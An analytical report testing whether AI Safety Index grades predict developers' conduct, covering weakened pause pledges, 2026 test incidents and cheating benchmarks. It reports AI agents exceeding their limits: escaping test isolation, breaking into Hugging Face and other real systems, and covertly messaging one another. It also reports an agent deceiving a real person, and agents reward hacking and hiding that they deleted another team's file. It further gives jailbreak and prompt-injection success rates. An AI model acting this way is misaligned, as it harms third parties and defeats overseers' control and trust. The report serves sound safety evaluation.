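The December grade wasn't in force when xAI made its June revision, so the last column uses xAI's July grade. Using xAI's revision of 30 December 2025 would be cleaner, because the December grades were in force by then. That revision weakened only one commitment, but the three correlations are the same as with the June revision (−0.4, −0.8 and −0.4).

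OpenAI is missing because it hadn't replaced its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. If leaving a framework alone counts as weakening 0% of it, OpenAI can join the comparison in the bottom row. The correlation then rises to −0.1 with the December grades, or to 0 with xAI at its July grade. No version of the calculation gives a positive correlation.

These figures are still very weak evidence. If the grades were unrelated to weakening, a sample of four companies would have a correlation of −0.4 or lower more than a third of the time. The result also depends heavily on Anthropic. Among the other three companies, using their December grades, the correlation is 0.5 on the first measure and −0.5 when additions are counted.

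Counting additions moves Meta from second-best to best, because it added 57 commitments in April 2026, far more than any other company. The additions may be valuable, but in the same revision Meta changed its rule for models that reach its "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Each of these changes counts once, as does Microsoft's decision to discuss possible improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six. A better measure would give more weight to the commitments that determine whether a dangerous model gets released.

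Grades might instead predict how openly a company discloses its changes. By Zhu's stricter standard, Google DeepMind failed to identify 48% of its changes, and Meta and Anthropic each failed to identify about 67%. If xAI, which gave no account of its changes, is counted as failing to identify all of them, the rank correlation between the December grades and openness is 0. But Anthropic and Meta are so close that the correlation would have been 0.6 if coders had judged one more of Anthropic's 86 changes to be disclosed.

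### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic's version 3.0 is the most important of these revisions, because it removed the best-known safety promise in the industry.

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements for more capable models. It first loosened this commitment in October 2024, before the first AI Safety Index. Under the revised policy, if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, the company would "act promptly" to reduce the risk, and its executives could approve interim measures. In its changelog, Anthropic nevertheless described its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards as unchanged. It still promised to pause training, but only if a new model needed stronger security than the company had in place.

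Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, ended the general promise. The company now commits to delays in two situations, both of which depend on competitors and involve a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
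- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own measures are at least as good.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the case that worries people most. It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but its earlier promise to protect more capable models from theft by well-resourced attackers became a recommendation for the whole industry.

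Anthropic mainly argues that one company can't make AI safe alone. It says that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of it.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. According to the research organisation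 RAND, nobody could yet achieve the highest level of security Anthropic had considered.

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a bad incentive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause.

Williams and Freund also give the case against the change. Breaking a pledge to pause would have attracted attention from the public and perhaps regulators. A company that admits to high risk in a report and defends releasing the model anyway probably won't attract the same attention. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. Williams and Freund still concluded that admitting the limits was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow in practice.

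How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm its promise had been. Since 2024, a footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, but he admitted that they could easily give the impression of being binding. The weakening is smaller if measured against the policy with its footnote than against what the public understood. Using the public's understanding seems fairer, because Anthropic benefited from that impression and, as Williams and Freund note, failed to correct it.

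### Four loosened pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute, which reported the four loosened pledges, campaigns for strict limits on AI, and Axios noted that several of its reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. But the texts Zhu quotes support the general finding.

These changes also happened at different times. In April 2025, OpenAI, then graded D+, gave itself permission to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind had a C− in September 2025, when it first allowed comparisons with competitors' risks to inform its release decisions. Only Anthropic's version 3.0 and Meta's new release rule came after the December 2025 grades, so the four cases can't all test those grades, even though the institute reported them together.

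The evidence also doesn't establish that the leaders behaved worse than the rest, because only one of the five other companies in the July index, xAI, had a framework. xAI also loosened a rule about releasing models, though outside the period the institute examined. Its framework had required a model to be dishonest in less than half of the cases on MASK, a public test. In June 2026, xAI replaced this requirement with a general statement that it applies criteria for acceptable risk.

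### Did Anthropic have more to lose?

The best defence of the grades is that, as noted earlier, only a company that has made promises can drop them. If OpenAI and the three companies without frameworks in the December index (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) were counted as having weakened nothing, the rank correlation for all eight companies would be −0.51. However, counting them this way would give companies credit for never having promised anything.

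Among companies that have frameworks, the number of commitments doesn't explain the result. Anthropic's old policy had 69, compared with 49 for Meta, 48 for xAI and 39 for Google DeepMind. But the bottom row of the table adjusts for this, and Anthropic still weakened 81% of its old text.

The strength of the promises may explain more. A company that writes "we will pause" has more room to weaken its promise than one that writes "we may consider pausing." SaferAI favors firm wording, so it rewards the promises that companies can later weaken most. Researchers could test this explanation with Zhu's published data by comparing only commitments that started out equally firm.

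Anthropic's rewrite can also be read more generously. A company needs to remove rules it is no longer willing to obey only if it expects to follow its framework, so rewriting could be a sign that the document matters inside the company. For outsiders, however, the pledge disappeared before keeping it could require any sacrifice. Anthropic also can no longer break the pledge, so a study that counted only broken promises would make the company look more reliable for having dropped it.

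Anthropic's framework was weaker after the rewrite, but the institute's reviewers still gave it a B− in July 2026, the highest grade in that domain. OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged the company to reverse it. The December grades therefore correctly predicted which company would have the highest-graded framework in July, but not which would keep its framework's text intact.

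Version 3.0 also added new promises, and Anthropic has kept some of them so far. The company committed to publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August. It also began publishing safety goals with target dates. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal of building an automated system to find weaknesses in its safeguards almost three months early. These goals are explicitly not binding, however, and Anthropic assesses its own progress.

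Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause was voluntary, since Anthropic had earlier dropped its pledge to pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. Anthropic's current framework relies mostly on the company's willingness. Since April 2026 it has stated that the company is free to pause whenever it sees fit, which also leaves the company free to resume.

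## Incidents, and why counting them misleads

People worry about late safety reports and weakened frameworks mainly because they expect these to lead to harm. If safety grades track that danger, companies with low grades should later have more incidents. In 2026, the most serious known cases of AI models acting without permission came instead from companies near the top of the AI Safety Index. But the number of incidents depends on how much a company does and how hard people look for problems, as well as how safe the company is.

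### Three kinds of incident

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Our World in Data uses much the same definition for its chart of cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. The definition covers three very different things:

- *Harm to users.* A product hurts people in ordinary use, as when a chatbot encourages someone who is suicidal.
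- *Misuse by customers.* Someone deliberately uses a model to do harm, for example to commit fraud or make fake sexual images.
- *Unauthorised actions.* A model does something that neither its developer nor its user asked for or would have allowed, such as breaking into a real company's computers during a test.

One event can fall into more than one of these categories. In July 2026, software developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). That was both an unauthorised action and harm to users.

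Readers can reasonably expect a safety grade to predict some patterns, but no grade can predict a particular event. Because raters examine a company's safeguards, its grade should predict how easily criminals succeed in misusing its models, though not how many will try. The grade should also give some idea of whether the company tests its products for well-known dangers to users.

Unauthorised actions are harder to foresee, even for the developer. Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment as severe as what it later found. A rater working from the company's documents is unlikely to do better. But a rater can ask whether a company isolates and monitors its models, which affects how far a model gets before someone stops it.

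### The incidents and the grades in force

The table, compiled for this report, sets the main incidents beside the overall grades from the Future of Life Institute.

| Incident | Kind | Happened | Became public | Grade in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide of a ChatGPT user (OpenAI) | Harm to users (alleged) | 2 July 2025 | Through a lawsuit | C, 2nd of 7 |
| Grok's antisemitic posts (xAI) | Harm to users | 8 July 2025 | At once | D, 4th of 7 |
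| Grok's sexualised images (xAI) | Misuse | From 25 December 2025 | Within days | D, 4th of 8 |
| One intrusion during a test (Anthropic) | Unauthorised action | January 2026 | September 2026 | C+, 1st of 8 |
| Three intrusions during tests (Anthropic) | Unauthorised action | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | C+, 1st |
| Three intrusions during tests (Google) | Unauthorised action | May 2026 | September 2026 | C, 3rd of 8 |
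| Intrusion into Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Unauthorised action | July 2026 | 16–21 July 2026 | C, 2nd of 9 |
| Intrusion during a test (Meta) | Unauthorised action | By August 2026 | 5 August 2026 | D or D+, depending on the date |

The two Grok scandals fit the grades fairly well. In July 2025 the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X, and xAI later announced new filters, according to the AI Incident Database's *xAI* page. The posts appeared a day before xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, so the missing card can't have caused them, though both may reflect the same habits.

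The image scandal followed an update to Grok in late December 2025. TIME cites one estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A grade should reflect weak safeguards against an obvious kind of misuse, but xAI's overall D put it in the middle of the ranking. Its F for Current Harms was a much clearer warning, though that domain is the obvious one to check only in hindsight.

Lawsuits are harder to match with a grade. According to the AI Incident Database, the mother of a 24-year-old woman in Montreal sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated her daughter's thoughts of self-harm and criticised crisis hotlines. The daughter died eight days after the evidence cut-off for the July 2025 index. But she had used ChatGPT since 2023, so OpenAI probably made many of the relevant decisions when its grade was lower or before it had one.

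Google also faces wrongful-death suits, as the Future of Life Institute noted in its July 2026 report. Google's grade was C− or C throughout the year before that report's cut-off. None of these claims is proof that a chatbot caused a death. A product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in crisis whatever the company does, so the number of suits partly reflects how popular the product is.

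### The intrusions of 2026

The most serious unauthorised action took place during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability. *Agents*, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They worked together across separate tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

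OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth. In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the test set-up had left it connected.

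The same outside testing company, Irregular, had built these tests. Its tests also led to Google's three intrusions (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*) and to Meta's. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that configuration errors were behind the Meta and Anthropic cases, whereas OpenAI's agent found its own way onto the internet.

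The companies classified similar events differently. In July, Anthropic considered its first three cases closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In September, after a longer analysis, it concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had disregarded evidence that their targets were real. Google said its cases caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

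An analyst who counted only acknowledged misalignment would therefore record four cases for Anthropic and none for Google. Part of that difference may be real, since Google's model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, while one of Anthropic's models recognised that its target was real and carried on. But Anthropic's count would have risen from zero to four mostly because the company changed its mind.

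### The case that the grades failed

The four companies with confirmed intrusions during their tests are the top four in the July 2026 index. None of the other five graded companies appears to have disclosed one. If intrusions were unrelated to grades, the chance that these four would be the top four of nine would be 1 in 126, or 0.8%. Recorded intrusions were therefore quite closely associated with higher grades, the opposite of what we would expect if high grades predicted safer conduct.

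The dates weaken this result a little. Most of the disclosures came within weeks of the July grades, but several of the intrusions were older. The December 2025 grades were in force for Google's cases and for at least two of Anthropic's. Meta was sixth of eight in that edition, so the affected companies' ranks add up to 12 (1 + 2 + 3 + 6). Of the 70 ways to choose four companies out of eight, four have a sum of 12 or less, a probability of 5.7%. These calculations are original to this report, and they treat the companies as independent, although one tester's mistakes affected three of the four. They also test an outcome that drew attention only because the events were striking.

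Even so, luck is not the most plausible explanation. The important question is whether the top companies' models were more dangerous in the same circumstances, or whether these companies had more opportunities for an intrusion and were more likely to report one.

### Exposure, risk and detection

A simple formula separates these possibilities:

recorded incidents = exposure × risk × detection

Here *exposure* means the number of opportunities for an incident, such as test runs or conversations with users, *risk* is the probability of an incident at each one, and *detection* is again the probability that the public learns of it. The formula gives an average, so the actual number will vary by luck. Exposure should include only opportunities in which an incident could happen, so a test run of a model too weak to break into anything adds nothing to the exposure to intrusions.

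In the following example, with invented numbers, Firm A is safer than Firm B but has a much worse record.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (test runs) | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Risk per run | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Incidents that occur | 10 | 5 |
| Detection | 80% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 8 | 1 |

Firm A has a fifth of Firm B's incident rate per run, but it does ten times as many runs and detects four times the share of its incidents. It therefore records eight times as many incidents as Firm B (10 × 4 / 5). If Firm B's incidents are independent of one another, it would record none 37% of the time by chance.

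Dividing by exposure only partly solves the problem. Firm A would have one recorded incident per 25,000 runs and Firm B one per 20,000, so the two would look almost equally safe. An analyst also has to correct for differences in detection to recover the fivefold difference.

Better monitoring can make a company's record look worse while the company becomes safer. Suppose Firm B starts watching its tests closely, which halves its risk and raises detection from 20% to 80%. Its actual incidents fall from 5 to 2.5, but its recorded incidents rise from 1 to 2.

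Total incidents matter as well as risk per run. Firm A still causes twice as many incidents as Firm B, so a regulator who wants to reduce total harm might reasonably pay more attention to Firm A, even though its engineers are more careful.

### How much exposure and detection explain

Exposure clearly contributed to the intrusions of 2026. Axios reported that companies such as Anthropic run hundreds of thousands of tests on their models, or more. At that volume, even a rare failure will happen many times. A company that had never hired Irregular could not have had an accident in one of Irregular's tests. The AI Safety Index gives credit for outside testing, and OpenAI came first for Risk Assessment in July 2026 partly because it works with a variety of testers. The index therefore rewards a practice that also gives a company more chances to have an incident.

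Differences in ability are a less convincing excuse. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown security flaws that weaker models might have missed. But Anthropic's and Google's models used only basic techniques, which models from lower-graded companies might well have used in the same faulty tests.

Detection made an even clearer difference. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and found three intrusions across six runs. It then found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. Finally, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything wrong. Without these searches, Anthropic's record might still show no intrusions.

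The ranking by number of intrusions also depends on when an analyst counts. On 1 August 2026 the public record included three intrusions for Anthropic, one for OpenAI and none for Google or Meta. By 19 September Anthropic had four, Google three and Meta one. Google's intrusions had happened in May, and Irregular said it notified the affected developers in late July. Google confirmed them only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Meta had a lower grade than Google but confirmed its case six weeks earlier.

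However, two pieces of evidence count against the top companies even after allowing for exposure and detection.

On 12 May, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. But the people who led the response to a related outage in early July didn't know how significant the earlier activity was, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert and five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. Running many tests makes an accident more likely, but it doesn't explain why a warning didn't reach the people who needed it.

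The other is an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute gave agents a hacking challenge, and some of them acted outside its scope on the open internet, in one case by trying to deceive a real person. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none.

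This comparison is fairer than one between companies' own disclosures because a single institute ran all the tests and investigated them together, so differences in companies' willingness to report can't explain the result. The model that did worst came from the company with the highest grade. But the comparison covers only one challenge, and the models may have differed in ability and in how many runs they had. Muncaster (2026) notes in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that the institute had also switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. The grades cover a company's safeguards as well as its models, so the challenge didn't test everything the grades measure.

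Experts disagree about how much such cases reveal about particular companies. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stokel-Walker that the agents had been built to hack and did so, and that talk of "going rogue" can hide the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, took the behaviour more seriously. He argued that the problem seems hard to fix, since it appeared at several developers that all have strong financial reasons to prevent it. If he is right, a ranking of companies would predict these incidents poorly, because the companies share most of the risk.

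The index did better as a warning about the industry than as a ranking. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+ for Existential Safety, the domain that covers internal monitoring and control. The Future of Life Institute also urged OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before using them widely. These were reasonable warnings. But Meta, xAI and the four other companies ranked below Google DeepMind all received an F in that domain, and only Meta among those six is known to have had an intrusion.

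Exposure and detection can also be used to excuse any result. Defenders of a high-graded company can call it safe if it has few incidents, and active and honest if it has many. To avoid this, they would need to provide numbers. Anthropic's first search gives a rate of 6 in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A comparison would require the same figure from OpenAI, Google and Meta, for similar tests and with an equally thorough search.

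### What incident databases can say about a developer

The number of incidents in a public database depends heavily on what the database includes. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). The OECD's monitor records nearly that many in an average month. It has averaged more than 300 a month and reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

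Figures for individual developers are much weaker. Of the incidents involving the ten developers reported most often since 2015, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 14% to OpenAI and 10% to Meta. The developer is unknown in almost half of all reported incidents. OpenAI's numbers rose sharply in 2023, after it launched ChatGPT, a rise consistent with greater exposure. An older count by the software company Surfshark put Facebook first with 48 incidents, followed by Tesla with 40 and OpenAI with 39. Facebook's total included job advertisements that its algorithm allegedly showed mainly to younger men, a problem that has little to do with the safety of advanced models.

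The entries under one company's name can be just as varied. The AI Incident Database's page on xAI includes Grok's antisemitic posts, alleged crimes by people who used Grok, and pollution from the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre. The database's page on OpenAI includes two mass shootings, a dispute over an actress's voice, and a lawyer who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. It also lists the Hugging Face intrusion among the incidents that harmed OpenAI, presumably because the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems too.

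Databases also divide events into incidents inconsistently. The OECD's monitor has two entries from the same day for what appears to be a single intrusion by Meta's model. One, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), lists economic harm and says that the model altered another company's systems. The other, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), lists reputational harm and says that no damage occurred. The monitor has one entry for GPT-5.6's deletions of files and databases, while the AI Incident Database has separate entries for two of the affected users. In that database, the millions of sexualised images that Grok produced count as one incident, and so do the alleged crimes of one photographer who used Grok.

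Incidents during testing barely appear in these records. MIT says only 2% of the incidents in its tracker occurred before a model's release. Yet Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of models behaving problematically, many of them in internal tests. Most were not known to have caused real harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. If the companies published every case as a separate incident, the cases would outnumber the entries in the AI Incident Database many times over.

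Incident databases also rarely include the developer's response. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) covers 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, of which only 48 (5%) had reports tagged as responses. For most of the others, an analyst can't tell from the database whether the company investigated or fixed anything.

Misuse is the kind of incident whose count depends most on a company's willingness to look for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company found and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. OpenAI publishes similar reports, and the Future of Life Institute listed them among OpenAI's achievements in its July 2026 index. Such reports can raise both a company's grade and its number of known incidents. A developer that never checked for misuse would have nothing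 to publish, so a simple count would make it look safer.

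## Independent tests of models as a measure of conduct

Incident counts are misleading because companies differ so much in exposure and detection. An outside tester can largely remove both differences by giving every model the same tasks the same number of times and checking every run the same way. Any gap in the results should then come from the models or from luck.

Collections of user complaints lack the controls of independent tests. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved, gathered from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. Nobody has verified these reports, and popular agents will attract more of them.

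But a test of a finished model covers much less than a safety grade. It doesn't measure how a company protects its models from theft, treats whistleblowers or behaves when a competitor is about to overtake it. Public tests also rarely include unreleased models, which can be more dangerous. OpenAI said one such model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

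Models may also behave differently in a test than they do in actual use. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents. Many agents that rarely cheated alone did so after seeing a teammate cheat, which a test of single agents would miss. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of these agents cheated too.

### Gray Swan's cheating test

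On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures *reward hacking*, which means cheating to pass a check without doing the task properly.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

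The table shows some of the results for the 20 tested models alongside the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades. The figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 come from Gray Swan's site, and the others from Faisal.

| Model | Developer | Developer's grade | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | C, 2nd of 9 | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | C, 2nd | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | C+, 1st | 4.1% |
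| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | C+, 1st | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | C, 3rd | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C+, 1st | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | C, 3rd | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | F, 7th | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | C, 3rd | 62.8% |

Gray Swan also tested four *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. They cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

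The margins of error are wide. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end nearly reaches the scores of GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. Repeating each scenario five times helps only a little, because a different set of 25 scenarios might have suited another model better. The order of the three leading companies is therefore uncertain, but error of this size can't explain the gap of more than 40 points between Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7.

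Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it tests. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* reports that Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, is on OpenAI's board. OpenAI's models took the first four places in the cheating test.

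None of this shows that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI. The company is also developing 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, and it still published very poor results for an Nvidia model. But outsiders can't fully check the cheating test. Gray Swan publishes the data but keeps the test items private so that developers' models don't learn them in training, so nobody else can repeat the test. The best check would be a similar test by someone with no ties to any developer.

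### Did the grades match the results?

OpenAI's best model ranks first, followed by those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The July index ranks the developers in the same order, except that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI. All four models came out after the index's evidence cut-off of 3 June, so its panellists couldn't have taken these results into account.

The rank correlation for the four companies is 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15), or 0.8. In the permutation test described earlier, four of the 24 possible orders match the grades at least this well, so a match this good or better would occur by chance 17% of the time. All calculations in this section are original to this report.

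Adding Z.ai, fifth in the index, could strengthen the result. If its best model cheated more often than Gemini 4 Neon and less often than Grok 4.7, as all four open-weight models did, the correlation for five companies would be 0.9, and the probability of getting one at least that high by luck would fall to 4.2%. If Z.ai ranked one place higher or lower for cheating, the correlation would stay at 0.8. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular also caught Z.ai's GLM-5.3 cheating, but Irregular used different tasks, so its results don't show where Z.ai would rank in Gray Swan's test.

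This is one of the better results for the index so far, because the outcome is recent, independent and measured the same way for every company. Most of the agreement again comes from the gap between the leaders and the rest. A forecast that tied the three leaders and put them ahead of xAI would have a correlation of 0.77, almost as high as the full ranking's. The result also depends on choosing this benchmark out of 17 and on judging each company by its best model.

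### One company, very different models

Ranking companies by their worst models moves Google below xAI to last place, because Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than any other model in the test. If OpenAI stays ahead of Anthropic, the ranking's correlation with the July grades falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and adding Z.ai between Anthropic and xAI would not change that.

Google's best and worst models are 55 points apart, a larger gap than most of those between companies. Its best model is seven points behind OpenAI's. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5.

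A customer therefore can't infer from a single grade for Google how often its agents cheat, because the average depends on which models people use. Suppose customers used only Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and ran 90% of their tasks on Neon. Agents would then cheat in 13.5% of runs (0.9 × 8.0 + 0.1 × 62.8). If customers ran 90% of their tasks on Flash instead, the figure would be 57.3%, worse than Grok 4.7. A shift in usage alone could change Google's overall record from much better than xAI's to worse.

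Scoring each company by its best or worst model also skews the comparison, because a company with many models in the test has more chances of a very good or very bad score than a company with one. An analyst could avoid this by choosing one model per company in advance, such as the one with the most users, but companies rarely publish usage figures by model. The newest flagship is easier to identify, but companies usually put the most work into it, so its score may overstate how well their other models would do.

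A regulator worried about a catastrophe should look at a company's worst model, because a good average offers little reassurance if one widely used model is dangerous. A customer who has already chosen a model needs that model's score, not the company's grade.

### Other dangers, other rankings

The order changes with the danger tested as well as the model. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or web page, to take control of the agent. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to these attacks in Gray Swan's tests. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

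A different test supports the finding about Gemini but also shows that the model's resistance has limits. The security company PromptArmor wrote in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark was the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in advertising how effective its attacks are.

Gray Swan also measured how often attackers could get around a model's safeguards to obtain help with weapons. For chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. OpenAI's models did better than Google's, as they did in the cheating test, but the gap was much narrower for biological weapons.

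A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against persistent attackers. If attempts were independent, someone seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and a company may ban them. Still, the safeguards also weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests.

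Gray Swan also runs contests in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the version that opened in October offered prizes of $300,000. In the November round, attackers broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%. Counting successes per attempt adjusts for some models being attacked more often than others, and hiding the names stops contestants from targeting a company they dislike.

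No single ranking of companies can match two outcomes that put the companies in different orders. If Google is behind OpenAI on cheating but ahead on prompt injection, an overall grade will be wrong about one of those outcomes. The AI Safety Index's separate domain grades could in principle reflect such differences, but none of its six domains covers how reliably agents behave.

### The UK institute's cheating rates

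In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of tests in which a model has to hack into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. Each task has rules about what the model may attack. AISI counted a model as cheating if it broke those rules or went outside the task, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the software that ran the test.

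All five models tried to cheat. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, gives these rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% (60 of 475) |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% (54 of 475) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

Both Anthropic models did better than all three OpenAI models, which agrees with the AI Safety Index but is the reverse of Gray Swan's result. If the developer made no difference, the two Anthropic models would still take the top two places one time in ten. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is 2.3 points, which chance could easily explain if both had a similar number of runs.

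The two studies may disagree because OpenAI improved, as the models in Gray Swan's test are newer. The tasks in that test are also ordinary office and software work, not hacking. Anthropic did well in July, but its later model Mythos 5 did worst in the institute's other hacking challenge.

A single tester still can't detect cheating equally well in every model. AISI used a language model to look for cheating in the records of each run. This monitor may miss some cases, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If that affected its results, the monitor probably missed some cheating by these two models, and OpenAI's true rates would be even higher. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

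*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers a partial solution. It deliberately includes opportunities to cheat, and software automatically detects whether a model takes them, so the results don't depend on a person or a language model noticing something odd. But it can reliably detect only the kinds of cheating that its designers planned for.

### Could capability explain the order?

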